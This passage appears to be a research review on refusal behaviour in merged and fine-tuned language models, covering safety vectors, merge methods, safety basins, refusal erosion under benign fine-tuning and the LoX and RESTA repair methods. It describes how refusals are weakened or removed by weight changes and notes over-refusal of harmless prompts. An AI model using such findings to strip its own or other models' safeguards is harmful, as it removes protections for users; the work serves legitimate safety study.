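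Something like this seems to happen in real models. Kasliwal and colleagues ranked parts of each layer by how much they contributed to refusal, then trained a contrastive vector confined to the highest-ranked parts. As a check, they repeated the training with the lowest-ranked parts. On Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five kinds of harm, the refusal rate for harmful prompts rose from 25.8% to 65.0% with the highest-ranked parts and to 44.7% with the lowest-ranked. On Gemma-3-4B, it rose from 22.6% to 69.0% with the highest-ranked parts and to 65.4% with the lowest-ranked.

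Kasliwal and colleagues take the Llama gap as confirmation that their ranking finds the parts that matter, and it is decent evidence for Llama. The Gemma result is evidence against this, because training the parts ranked least important produced almost as much refusal, though the model then refused 26.4% of harmless health prompts instead of 9.6%. So it may be possible to add refusals nearly anywhere, even if the original ones depend on something more specific.

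Some repairs added more refusal than had been lost, which is also evidence against simple replacement. Seth and colleagues' mathematics model had lost about 3 points of refusal and gained 19 from the vector. Many different vectors also work, including the difference from a less safe copy, a whole chat vector and the correction that Li and colleagues trained on damaged models. *LSSF* (2026) uses only a low-rank part of a safety vector, and *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) writes the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights. These could all be versions of one underlying change, but that assumption isn't needed to explain why they work.

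Adding enough of v might restore refusals even if μ were zero and the refusals had failed for some unrelated reason, so RESTA's success doesn't show that fine-tuning moved the model against the safety vector. Measuring the cosine between d and v would test this directly. If the cosine were clearly negative, and more negative in models that had lost more refusals, that would support the equation as a description of the damage.

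Fierro and Roger found preliminary evidence that measuring the similarity between a fine-tuning change and an "evil" weight vector can reveal emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly much more broadly. The same measurement for refusals would require only the weights that the RESTA experiments already produced.

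## Merging a model trained to refuse with one trained to grade harm

Adding weight changes that make a model refuse can damage the model's other skills. Choudhary and colleagues tested this with two safety skills, refusing harmful requests and grading how harmful a request is. They fine-tuned one copy of Google's small instruction-tuned model Gemma-3-1B-IT for each skill, then merged the two copies. The merged models kept most of the refusals but lost nearly all of the grading ability.

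### Two copies of one model

The refusal model was trained on about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a dataset for teaching models to refuse disguised harmful requests. The grading model was trained on about 9,000 medical prompts from CARES, each with a harm level from 0 to 3. Choudhary and colleagues gave the two models equal weight in every merge. They measured how often each model gave the right harm level, refused WildJailbreak attacks, and refused harmless prompts.

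| Model | Correct harm level (%) | Attacks refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before fine-tuning | 0.3 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 26.2 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 19.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 19.5 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 25.7 |
| DARE merge, with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 27.1 |

The linear and SLERP merges gave essentially the same result, as expected for such closely related models. The linear merge's refusal rate was 6.9 points lower than the refusal model's on attacks and 7.2 points lower on harmless prompts. It refused less often in general and was no better at telling attacks from harmless prompts.

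Both parents come from the same instruction-tuned model, so dilution of the chat vector can't explain these results. If r is the change in weights from refusal training and g is the change from grading training, the linear merge adds half of each to the original Gemma.

### Perpendicular vectors of unequal size

The vectors r and g are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they don't partly cancel as vectors pointing in opposite directions would. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the task vectors of randomly chosen models are mostly close to perpendicular too, so the low cosine isn't evidence that refusing and grading are unusually separate skills. This merge does show that two nearly perpendicular vectors can still fail to combine.

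Choudhary and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference in length between the two vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In each layer, the refusal vector has a length between 0.84 and 1.41 and the grading vector a length between 0.20 and 0.35, so the refusal vector is four to five times as long. One likely reason is that the refusal model trained on about 29 times as many examples.

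Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, give a short proof of why size might matter. Let δ be the length of g divided by the length of r. If the two vectors are perpendicular, then

$$\cos(r+g,\; r) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}, \qquad \cos(r+g,\; g) = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

When r is 4.5 times as long as g, the first cosine is 0.98 and the second is 0.22. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the merged model will behave almost entirely like the model with the longer vector.

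The formula gives only the direction of the sum, though, not the amount of g in it. The linear merge contains exactly half of g however long r is. A long r could still impair grading by changing the activations that g's changes act on. But half of g might have been too little for grading even without r. Averaging the grading model with the original Gemma would have tested this, but Choudhary and colleagues don't report such a merge.

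### How TIES favors the larger vector

Size matters more directly in TIES, because when two entries have opposite signs, TIES keeps the one with the larger magnitude. The example below uses invented numbers and skips the trimming step. The vectors r and g are exactly perpendicular, and r is about 4.2 times as long as g. The last column shows how far each result moves the model along g, as a share of g's length.

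| Vector (all numbers invented) | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Share of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal vector r | 6 | −4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Grading vector g | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Plain average of r and g | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TIES merge of r and g | 6 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | −0.75 |
| A quarter of r | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| TIES merge of g and a quarter of r | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.375 |

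The refusal vector r and the grading vector g have opposite signs at weights 1 and 4. The refusal entry is larger at both, so TIES keeps it whole and discards the grading entry. At weights 2 and 3, where the signs agree, TIES averages the entries. The result moves the model backward along g, which is worse for grading than leaving g out. The same happens with any two perpendicular vectors if one has the larger entry at every weight. If r is scaled to a quarter of its size, g has the larger entry at weight 4, and the merge keeps three eighths of g.

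This fits the scores, since the TIES merge graded 0.6% of prompts correctly and the linear merge 12.7%. In the real models, the refusal vector set the sign in 73.5% of conflicts, fewer than its length would suggest. If the entries of both vectors were normally distributed, a vector 4.5 times as long as the other would set the sign in about 86% of conflicts. Some of the refusal vector's length probably comes from a small number of very large entries.

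Choudhary and colleagues say that trimming also favors the larger vector. It shouldn't in standard TIES, because that method trims each vector separately and keeps the same fraction of entries from both.

### The rerun with less refusal data

Choudhary and colleagues trained a new refusal model on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges with the same grading model, to separate the effect of size from that of the amount of data.

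| Model | Correct harm level (%) | Attacks refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal model, 9,000 examples | 0.4 | 77.0 | 30.9 |
| Linear merge | 10.5 | 58.8 | 18.1 |
| SLERP merge | 10.5 | 58.8 | 18.1 |
| TIES merge | 0.4 | 69.2 | 20.9 |
| DARE merge, with TIES | 20.0 | 29.2 | 7.6 |

The paper presents the rerun as causal support for the size explanation, mainly because the DARE merge now graded better and refused far less. But that merge refused 29.2% of attacks and 7.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 28.7% and 7.1% for Gemma before any fine-tuning, so the refusal training had almost no remaining effect. Its grading accuracy was also close to the 25% expected from picking one of the four levels at random. DARE drops weight changes at random, and the paper reports no repeat runs.

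The linear merges are evidence against the size explanation. If grading was poor because the refusal vector was long, a shorter one should have improved it. Grading accuracy instead fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.5%. Both linear merges contain half of g, so the simplest explanation is that half of g isn't enough for accurate grading, whatever the other half of the merge is.

The size of the refusal vector may better explain why the refusals survived. Halving the original vector preserved 88% of the gain in refusals over the untuned Gemma, while halving the new one preserved 62%. Perhaps the longer training had changed the weights much more than refusing required, so halving the change did little harm.

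The rerun also changes refusal strength along with vector size. As Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge, the new refusal model refused less often to begin with, at 77.0% instead of 88.0%. They don't give the new vector's length, only that the share of weights that moved by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%. They suggest rescaling the original vectors to equal length before merging. This would be worth doing, but shrinking r to a quarter of its length would probably weaken its refusals too, so the effects of size and strength could again be hard to separate.

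### Did the merges forget how to grade?

The untuned Gemma gave the right harm level for 0.3% of the prompts. Random guessing among the four levels would be right about 25% of the time, so Gemma must have given very few answers that the scoring accepted as a harm level. It may have answered or discussed the medical question instead of giving a number.

The same could be true of the merges. A merged model that refuses a dangerous medical request when the correct answer is "3" gets no credit, even if it refused because it detected the danger. The paper's title says that refusal "overwrites recognition", but the experiment shows only that the merged models stopped producing correct grades. To test whether they also lost recognition, it would help to count the answers that contain any grade and to compare the probabilities that the merged model gives to the four levels. If those probabilities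 still ranked the prompts well, the merged model would still be able to distinguish levels of harm, even though it had stopped answering with grades.

The two skills also differ in difficulty. A refusal needs only a few stock words, while a correct grade needs the right format and the right choice among four levels. A control with the sizes reversed, pairing a large grading vector with a small refusal vector, would show whether the merged model follows the larger vector or defaults to the simpler behavior. All the results come from one pair of skills in one model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards.

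### The search for the attention heads

Choudhary and colleagues also tried to find which parts of the model each skill depends on, looking at its 104 attention heads, units that carry information from one word to another. For each model, they searched for the smallest set of heads that would keep performance within 3% of the original when they replaced every other head's output with its average value. The grading model needed 76 heads and the refusal model needed 63. The two sets shared 46 heads, leaving 30 that only the grading model needed and 17 that only the refusal model needed.

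| Merge | Grading-only heads still needed (of 30) | Refusal-only heads still needed (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 13 | 14 |
| SLERP | 20 | 12 |
| TIES | 13 | 13 |
| DARE, with TIES | 18 | 5 |

The linear and TIES merges' apparent bias toward the refusal heads means little, because the search results vary this much even when the model barely changes. The search found 13 grading-only heads in the linear merge and 20 in the SLERP merge, though the two are practically the same model. It also found 76 heads in the grading model in the first experiment and 62 in the second, though that model hadn't changed. Many different sets of heads must be good enough, and Choudhary and colleagues warn that each set is only one valid solution.

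The DARE merge still refused 85.3% of attacks, although it needed only 5 of the 17 refusal-only heads. Each merge also depended on four to eight heads that neither parent needed. So a merged model can refuse about as often as its parent while relying on a partly different set of heads, which makes it risky to treat any one set as the place where refusal is stored.

### Direct tests of size

Yoshida and colleagues tested the effect of vector length more cleanly, in image classifiers. They merged models for eight tasks and made one vector five to seven times longer by training that model at a higher learning rate. The separate models' average accuracy stayed about the same, at 89.3% compared with 89.9%. The accuracy of the TIES merge fell from 74.0% to 59.1%, and that of a task arithmetic merge fell from 70.4% to 63.6%. TIES lost more than twice as much, as one would expect if sign conflicts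 cause part of the loss.

They then shrank the long vector and briefly trained the shrunken model to imitate the original's predictions. This brought the TIES merge back to 73.1% and the task arithmetic merge to 70.0%. The training kept the model's skill constant while the vector's length changed, a control the Gemma experiment lacks. Shrinking alone may not be enough. *Task Alignment* (2026), a study of vision models, found that merges were worse when the vectors had very unequal lengths, but that rescaling them to the same length before averaging gave poor results.

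A refusal vector doesn't always dominate a merge. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) merged a safety specialist with specialists in mathematics, code, instruction following and multilingual questions, all from the Qwen 3.5 family. Plain averaging of the five shrinks each vector to a fifth of its size. With the four-billion-weight models, the averaged merge never refused more than 25.5% of HarmBench requests, however long the specialists had trained. Longer training raised the TIES merge's refusal rate from 51.5% to a peak of 68.5% at this size, but mostly lowered it with the two-billion-weight models. The paper doesn't give the safety specialist's own refusal rate, so it isn't clear how much either merge lost.

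### Selecting changes by importance

LED-Merging, the method from Ma and colleagues that protected refusals in some specialist merges, ignores the size of a change when deciding whether to keep it. It scores each weight by

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lvert\,\theta \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)\,\rvert$$

which estimates how much the loss on a task's examples would change if the weight were zero. The method keeps a change only if its weight scores highly in both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model.

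Merging Mistral with a mathematics specialist produced fewer harmful answers when a weight had to be important in both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. The merged model then gave harmful answers to 16.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 35.3% when importance in the pretrained model alone was enough and 58.0% when importance in the fine-tuned model alone was. Fewer changes meet both requirements, so some of the improvement may come from merging less.

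According to its abstract, LED-Merging preserves 95% of performance on other tasks, with a score of 52.4% on the GSM8K mathematics test as an example. That score is for a merge of Llama 3 with mathematics and code specialists. Llama 3 alone scores 81.1% and the mathematics specialist 79.0%, so the merge kept about two thirds of either model's score. The Mistral merge was hardly better at GSM8K than the Mistral chat model alone. On a harder mathematics test it kept some of the specialist's gain, scoring 14.2% against the chat model's 9.7%.

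One merge that could no longer follow instructions responded to a dangerous request by repeating its own safety instructions and saying it didn't understand. Ma and colleagues therefore gave such merges no safety score. But they didn't test the remaining merges on harmless requests, so overcaution could be part of why the LED merge of Mistral gave far fewer harmful answers than either of its parents.

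### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured needless refusals in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They trained five versions each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on different preference data, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and two combinations of these. They then merged the five versions of each model by a dozen methods and compared the results with single models trained on mixtures of all the data.

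Their harmlessness score averages the share of safe answers to harmful prompts in SALAD-Bench and the share of prompts that a model answers in OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The table lists the two shares separately. RESM is the paper's own merging method.

| Model | Llama 3: safe answers (%) | Llama 3: harmless prompts answered (%) | Mistral: safe answers (%) | Mistral: harmless prompts answered (%) |
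|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 91.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Plain average | 91.7 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| TIES | 89.1 | 29.1 | 82.2 | 81.1 |
| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

RESM raised Llama 3's harmlessness score from 59.1 to 79.6, entirely because the model answered more harmless prompts. This is an improvement, since the original model refused nearly three quarters of those prompts. But Llama 3 gave slightly fewer safe answers, so RESM did not strengthen its refusal of harmful prompts. With Mistral, RESM increased both safe answers and answers to harmless prompts.

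None of these merges shows a collapse like the one in the Gemma experiment. All five models in each merge start from the same chat model, so the chat vector stays in place. The models also had the same kind of light preference training, which may have kept their vectors similar in size. The results are compatible with the size explanation but can't confirm it, because Yang and colleagues don't report the vectors' sizes.

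RESM is supposed to stop large updates from dominating. In each layer, it adds up the unusually large entries of every task vector and gives each model a weight equal to its share of the total:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\text{sum of model } i\text{'s unusually large entries}}{\text{the same sum over all models}}$$

The published formula gives more weight to models with larger updates, although Yang and colleagues say it gives them less. If the refusal vector's large entries added up to 4.5 times those of the grading vector, RESM would give the refusal vector a weight of 0.82 and the grading vector 0.18. The refusal vector's contribution would then be about 20 times the grading vector's, up from 4.5 times. This weighting added only 0.15 points to Llama 3's harmlessness score, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the method.

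## How lasting the changes are

How lasting a merge's effect on refusal is depends on whether it holds when users switch to another language, system prompt or wording, whether it survives further training, and whether someone can undo it with more arithmetic on the weights. Researchers have partly answered the first and third questions for merged models, but almost all the evidence on further training comes from fine-tuned models that nobody had merged.

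### Other languages and wordings

Merging can strengthen refusals in several languages at once. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B on harmful multilingual prompts. Both models were much less safe outside English, and fine-tuning them on instructions in a single language made them even less safe. Merged models were generally safer than these fine-tuned models, and some were at least as safe as a version trained specifically for safety.

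The chat vector has been tested more widely. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024), models with the chat vector mostly beat the original chat model on safety tasks in seven languages, but they scored 11 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. These results are only weak evidence about refusals because the safety tasks include truthfulness.

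Work on unmerged models suggests why refusals are weaker outside English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a refusal direction taken from one language also works in others, but that the activations for harmful and harmless requests are often harder to tell apart outside English. If merged models have the same problem, adding more of a safety vector may make them refuse more harmless requests in those languages as well as more harmful ones, though nobody seems to have checked this.

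Researchers have tested some merged models on harmful requests reworded to disguise them. The merges that Choudhary and colleagues made from their larger refusal model still refused most of these requests, while the chat vector gave a Chinese model only limited protection against role-play prompts. However, testing with a fixed list of such prompts can make a merge look safer than it is. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that prompts tailored to one model often stop working when its weights change slightly. They had only six such prompts for Llama 2, but caution still seems right, because a merged model that resists prompts written for its parent may be just as vulnerable to new ones.

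### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues' main experiment measured how far a chat model's weights can move before it stops refusing. They drew a random direction d, scaled it so that in each layer i it was as large as the layer's own weights, and added α times the result to the model:

$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat d), \qquad \hat d_i = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}\,\lVert \theta_i \rVert$$

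S is the percentage of 80 harmful requests that the model answered without a stock refusal phrase. At α = 0.1, the change to each layer is a tenth as large as the layer itself.

Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and the chat model Vicuna behaved similarly. For small α, the altered model was about as safe as the original. Beyond some value of α, it lost its refusals almost completely. Peng and colleagues compare this drop to a step and call the safe region around the original model a safety basin. Scores on exam questions changed more gradually, with no sudden drop. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version.

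Sample answers from Llama 2 show that the basin need not be symmetrical. At α = −0.25, the model solved a simple arithmetic problem and complied with a harmful request. At α = 0.25, it refused the request but gave a confused answer to the arithmetic problem. At α = ±0.5 it wrote nonsense, which keyword matching counts as compliance, so the outer parts of the curves partly reflect broken models. Llama Guard 2 gave a similar shape, and the text stayed fluent up to about α = 0.4, so the basin itself isn't an artefact of keyword matching.

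Besides testing random changes, Peng and colleagues merged the pretrained Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat at points along the straight line between them, with λ as the chat model's share. Merges close to the chat model were as safe as the chat model, so Llama 2 can apparently lose a little of its chat vector without refusing less. The measurement is poor near the pretrained model. When given the chat format, the pretrained model repeated the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, and the keyword matching counted this as a refusal.

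A sharp edge along such a line would matter a great deal for choosing λ. If refusals fade gradually, someone who lowers λ sees a small loss first and can stop. If there is a sharp edge, no refusals are lost at first, and then one more small step removes nearly all of them. A λ well inside the basin would therefore be safer than one near the edge, even if both gave the same refusal rate, because any later fine-tuning moves the weights again and could push them over the edge.

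Actual merges don't clearly show such an abrupt drop. It would require the model to stop refusing most harmful prompts at about the same λ, but many merges of chat models with specialists had intermediate rates of safe answers, between 70% and 90%. These merges could all have fallen within an abrupt drop, but a gradual decline is more likely. The Chinese model with half the chat vector fits either pattern. Testing more values of λ between the two parent models, with a judge that can recognize nonsense, would settle this for any particular pair.

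How far a model's weights move is also a poor guide to whether it stays safe. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 was added to its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning usually moves weights by less than that, yet it often weakens refusals. Training must therefore move the weights in directions where much smaller changes reduce safety. The difference between two trained models isn't a random direction either, so a model that tolerates random noise won't necessarily stay safe when merged.

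The basin also depends on the system prompt. Peng and colleagues score each basin by averaging 100 − S over random changes with α between −0.5 and 0.5, leaving out any model that refused nothing. A higher score means a safer basin.

| Model | Default system prompt | No system prompt | Llama 2's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | none supplied | 81.1 | 90.4 |
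| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 85.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

Some models depend heavily on their system prompt to refuse, most clearly the first Mistral model. According to the paper, Llama 2's prompt, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content, makes every model safer. However, two of the models scored lower with it than with their own prompts. The score measures the depth of a basin more than its width. It leaves out models that refused nothing, so a narrow basin with steep walls can score as high as a wide one, but someone choosing λ needs to know the width.

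These are randomly altered models. Apart from the Llama 2 line, which Peng and colleagues tested with and without the chat format, there is little direct evidence on how system prompts affect merges. Someone merging two models with different default prompts has to pick one, and judging by the table, this choice could change refusals as much as the merge does.

### Erosion by ordinary fine-tuning

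In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a chat model's refusals, though less than fine-tuning on harmful material does. The paper led to a large literature on the problem, which still affects newer models.

The broadest recent measurement is by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on each of five harmless datasets, using the same short low-rank training and repeating it three times per dataset with different random seeds. They sent each model 288 harmful requests, and a judge model counted the answers that complied. The table separates the versions whose compliance rose by at least 10 points from the rest.

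| Model | Complied before fine-tuning (%) | Versions that rose by 10 points or more (of 15) | Complied, those versions (%) | Complied, the other versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 9 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 9 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3 | 9 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3 | 4 | 18.1–23.6 | 1.7–15.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0 | 10 | 11.8–47.6 | 0.3–8.3 |
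| Qwen3 14B | 1.4 | 7 | 13.2–35.8 | 0.7–11.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1 | 9 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7 | 9 | 11.1–21.9 | 0.3–2.8 |

Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of two of these models on three of the datasets, and all 18 resulting models refused less. In total, 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models passed the 10-point threshold.

The kind of data mattered most. Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers, raised compliance by a median of 22 points, and a collection of programming instructions raised it by 15. School mathematics and medical exam questions usually changed it by only a few points, but mathematics raised OLMo 2's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Compliance also differed by up to 26 points when the same model was trained on the same data with different random seeds.

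*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B after training on GSM8K, the same school mathematics dataset that hardly affected that model in Cao and colleagues' tests. Differences in training and scoring could explain the discrepancy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, found that the measured loss of safety varied with the dataset, the length of training, the starting model and even the randomness allowed in the answers. A single before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence of how durable a model's refusals are in general.

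Refusals seem to weaken gradually, with no sign of a long safe period followed by a collapse. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, Cao and colleagues found that compliance had risen by 9 points after an eighth of the training and eventually rose by 22. Some other versions ended with rises of only 2 to 10 points. These figures are medians over several models, which would obscure a sudden change in any one of them.

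### Merged models under later training

No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a merged model on harmless data and counted its refusals before and after. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) has a similar design. It takes the weight changes from fine-tuning one version of a model, adds them to another version and trains the result further, but it tests the model's abilities and not its refusals. Adding the chat vector last, as Dorkin and colleagues did for Estonian, avoids any loss of refusals from further training until someone else fine-tunes the published model.

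Judging from the basin, a merge that keeps only part of the chat vector is probably closer to the edge than its instruction-tuned parent. The same fine-tuning should therefore remove more of the merge's refusals, even if both models refuse equally often at first. A merge that adds the whole chat vector to a specialist does not have this problem, though the specialist's own changes may have moved it closer to an edge in another direction.

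How long refusals last also seems to depend on how the model acquired them. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), further fine-tuning on harmless conversations undid newly added safety training in all four models tested. One model's harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.83. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had only Meta's original safety training, scored 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

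Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar with Llama 3.1 8B in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Extra training on refusals cut its unsafe answers from 6.2% to zero. But after low-rank fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the two versions with extra training gave 24.5% and 11.0% unsafe answers, compared with 2.4% for the version without it. With Qwen 2.5, however, the versions with extra training stayed safer.

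Safety learned earlier may last longer. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from an ordinary pretrained model with 1.7 billion weights. After the usual safety training, fine-tuning on mathematics raised its rate of harmful answers by 11.58 points. The rise was only 5.00 points when the model had first been trained to match the predictions of a teacher with safety built into its pretraining. Whether weight arithmetic could also transfer this durability is unknown.

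These results give conflicting evidence about how long refusals restored by a merge would last. Such refusals are added late, like the ones that wore off quickly. But a chat vector comes from the developer's own instruction tuning, which held up better in Llama 3 8B. The missing experiment, which would not be difficult, is to fine-tune a chat model and several of its merges on the same harmless data, using merges that initially refuse about as often as the chat model.

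### Extrapolating the safety update

The closest thing to a direct test is in *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents Low-Rank Extrapolation (LoX), a method for making refusals more durable. The method edits a model's weights by arithmetic before anyone fine-tunes it. Perin and colleagues then measured how well the edited model's refusals survived fine-tuning.

The method needs the weights from before and after safety training. For each table of weights W, let ΔW be the change that safety training made. A singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

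$$\Delta W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in the layer's output, each $v_i$ a direction in its input, and $s_i$ is the size of the piece. LoX keeps the whole change and adds an extra α times its k largest pieces:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{before}} + \Delta W + \alpha \sum_{i \le k} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Perin and colleagues set k to the smallest number of pieces that, when added alone to the original weights, made the model about as safe as the full change did. k was 6 for their main Llama 2 model and 3 for the others. With their usual α of 1.25, the k largest pieces have 2.25 times their original strength and the rest stay the same.

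A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the likely benefit of LoX. Suppose safety training moved a model by 1 along some direction, the model refuses as long as at least 0.5 of that shift remains, and fine-tuning removes 0.7. The ordinary model is left with 0.3 and stops refusing. After LoX, the model starts at 2.25, is left with 1.55, and still refuses.

Perin and colleagues safety-trained the pretrained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on either 22,500 or 65,600 examples, until none of the models gave harmful answers. A judge model then scored each fine-tuned model's answers to 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of answers that received the worst score.

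| Model and safety examples | Mathematics, no LoX (%) | Mathematics, LoX (%) | Alpaca, no LoX (%) | Alpaca, LoX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 22,500 | 47 | 13 | 69 | 56 |
| Llama 2, 65,600 | 11 | 0 | 32 | 9 |
| Mistral, 22,500 | 12 | 10 | 80 | 77 |
| Mistral, 65,600 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 66 |

LoX also cut the share of harmful answers from 52% to 7% when the Llama 2 model with more safety training was trained on Dolly. The model still learned its new task, solving 36.5% of the mathematics problems with LoX and 37.1% without it.

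LoX made almost no difference on Mistral after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and its protection weakened under heavier training. When Perin and colleagues trained on Dolly for longer and compared the most helpful models with and without LoX, it reduced harmful answers from 60% to 33%. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data worked better on Dolly and Alpaca, where 0% and 4% of answers were harmful, respectively. However, that method requires the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning, while a publisher can apply LoX without that cooperation.

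Even before fine-tuning, LoX lowered the main Llama 2 model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale. Some of the model's refusals shrank to "No" or "None", and at α = 1.5 it began to produce broken sentences. Extrapolating the whole safety update broke the text sooner, much as doubling the chat vector ruined Gemma. Perin and colleagues don't report how often the edited models refuse harmless requests, the obvious side effect to check for. They also tested only models they had aligned themselves, so it is unclear how LoX would work on a released chat model with a much larger instruction-tuning change.

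The LoX paper argues that fine-tuning counteracts the main directions of the safety update. As evidence, it reports that these directions account for a smaller share of the model's total change from its pretrained weights after fine-tuning. But the share would also fall if fine-tuning left those directions alone and added changes elsewhere. Suppose an update has length 3 along the main directions and 4 outside them, so its total length is 5 and the share is 0.6. If fine-tuning adds a change of length 5 perpendicular to both parts, the total rises to about 7.1 and the share falls to 0.42, although the length along the main directions is still 3. LoX can work in either case, because strengthening the main directions can make up for a loss along them or outweigh the effect of changes elsewhere.

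### Undoing a change

Weight arithmetic can reverse some losses of refusal, as RESTA and averaging with the instruction-tuned parent did. Reversal is the best tested of the three kinds of durability for merging, though most of the repaired models had lost their refusals through fine-tuning rather than an earlier merge.

A plain average is exactly reversible on paper. Anyone who has the merged weights, one parent and the merging weight can solve for the other parent:

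$$\theta_1 = \frac{\theta_{\text{merged}} - \lambda\,\theta_2}{1-\lambda}$$

TIES and DARE discard some of the weight changes made by fine-tuning, so the merged weights are not enough to reconstruct the original chat model. This hardly matters in practice, because it is easier to download that model again. The hard part is recovering the refusals while keeping the skill that motivated the merge.

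Repairing a model's safety by training can take very little data. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 8B's weights on 100 ordinary examples raised its unsafe answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. Ten safety examples were enough to reduce unsafe answers to zero in models damaged this way, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples. Knowledge scores stayed about the same during repair, though they don't measure needless refusals.

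The ten examples that restored refusals were chosen to teach them, while the hundred that removed refusals were unrelated to them, so the counts don't show that restoration is easier than removal. Refusals can disappear as a side effect of work done for another reason, but to bring them back, someone has to notice the loss, want to fix it, test the result, and repeat the process after the next round of fine-tuning. Some researchers try to reuse part of this work across models. Djuhera and colleagues point out that the safety-tuned model behind SafeMERGE needs training only once and can then repair models for many tasks, and *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable add-on for the same purpose. Average task accuracy was 90.12% after repair with the add-on, compared with 90.06% before.

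A publisher cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It can release a safer version, but the old copies and every merge made from them keep working, and only their owners can repair them. *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) counted nearly 30,000 merged models on Hugging Face. It also proposes a way for publishers to rearrange a model's weights before release so that the model works as before but merges made from it perform badly. The method is meant to protect intellectual property, and the paper measures how much accuracy the merges lose. A merge that fails at its task might still comply with harmful requests, so the method would need refusal tests before anyone relied on it for safety.

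## Evidence that refusal depends on a small part of the model

Researchers have changed how often a model refuses by altering a single direction in its activations, a few percent of its weights or a block of its layers. These results show control, meaning that changing the part is enough to change how often the model refuses. They don't by themselves establish necessity, meaning that the model can't refuse without the part, or exclusive storage, meaning that refusal is stored only there.

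Removing a fuse turns off the lights in a house until someone puts it back. The lights can't work without the fuse, but the wiring, bulbs and power supply are elsewhere.

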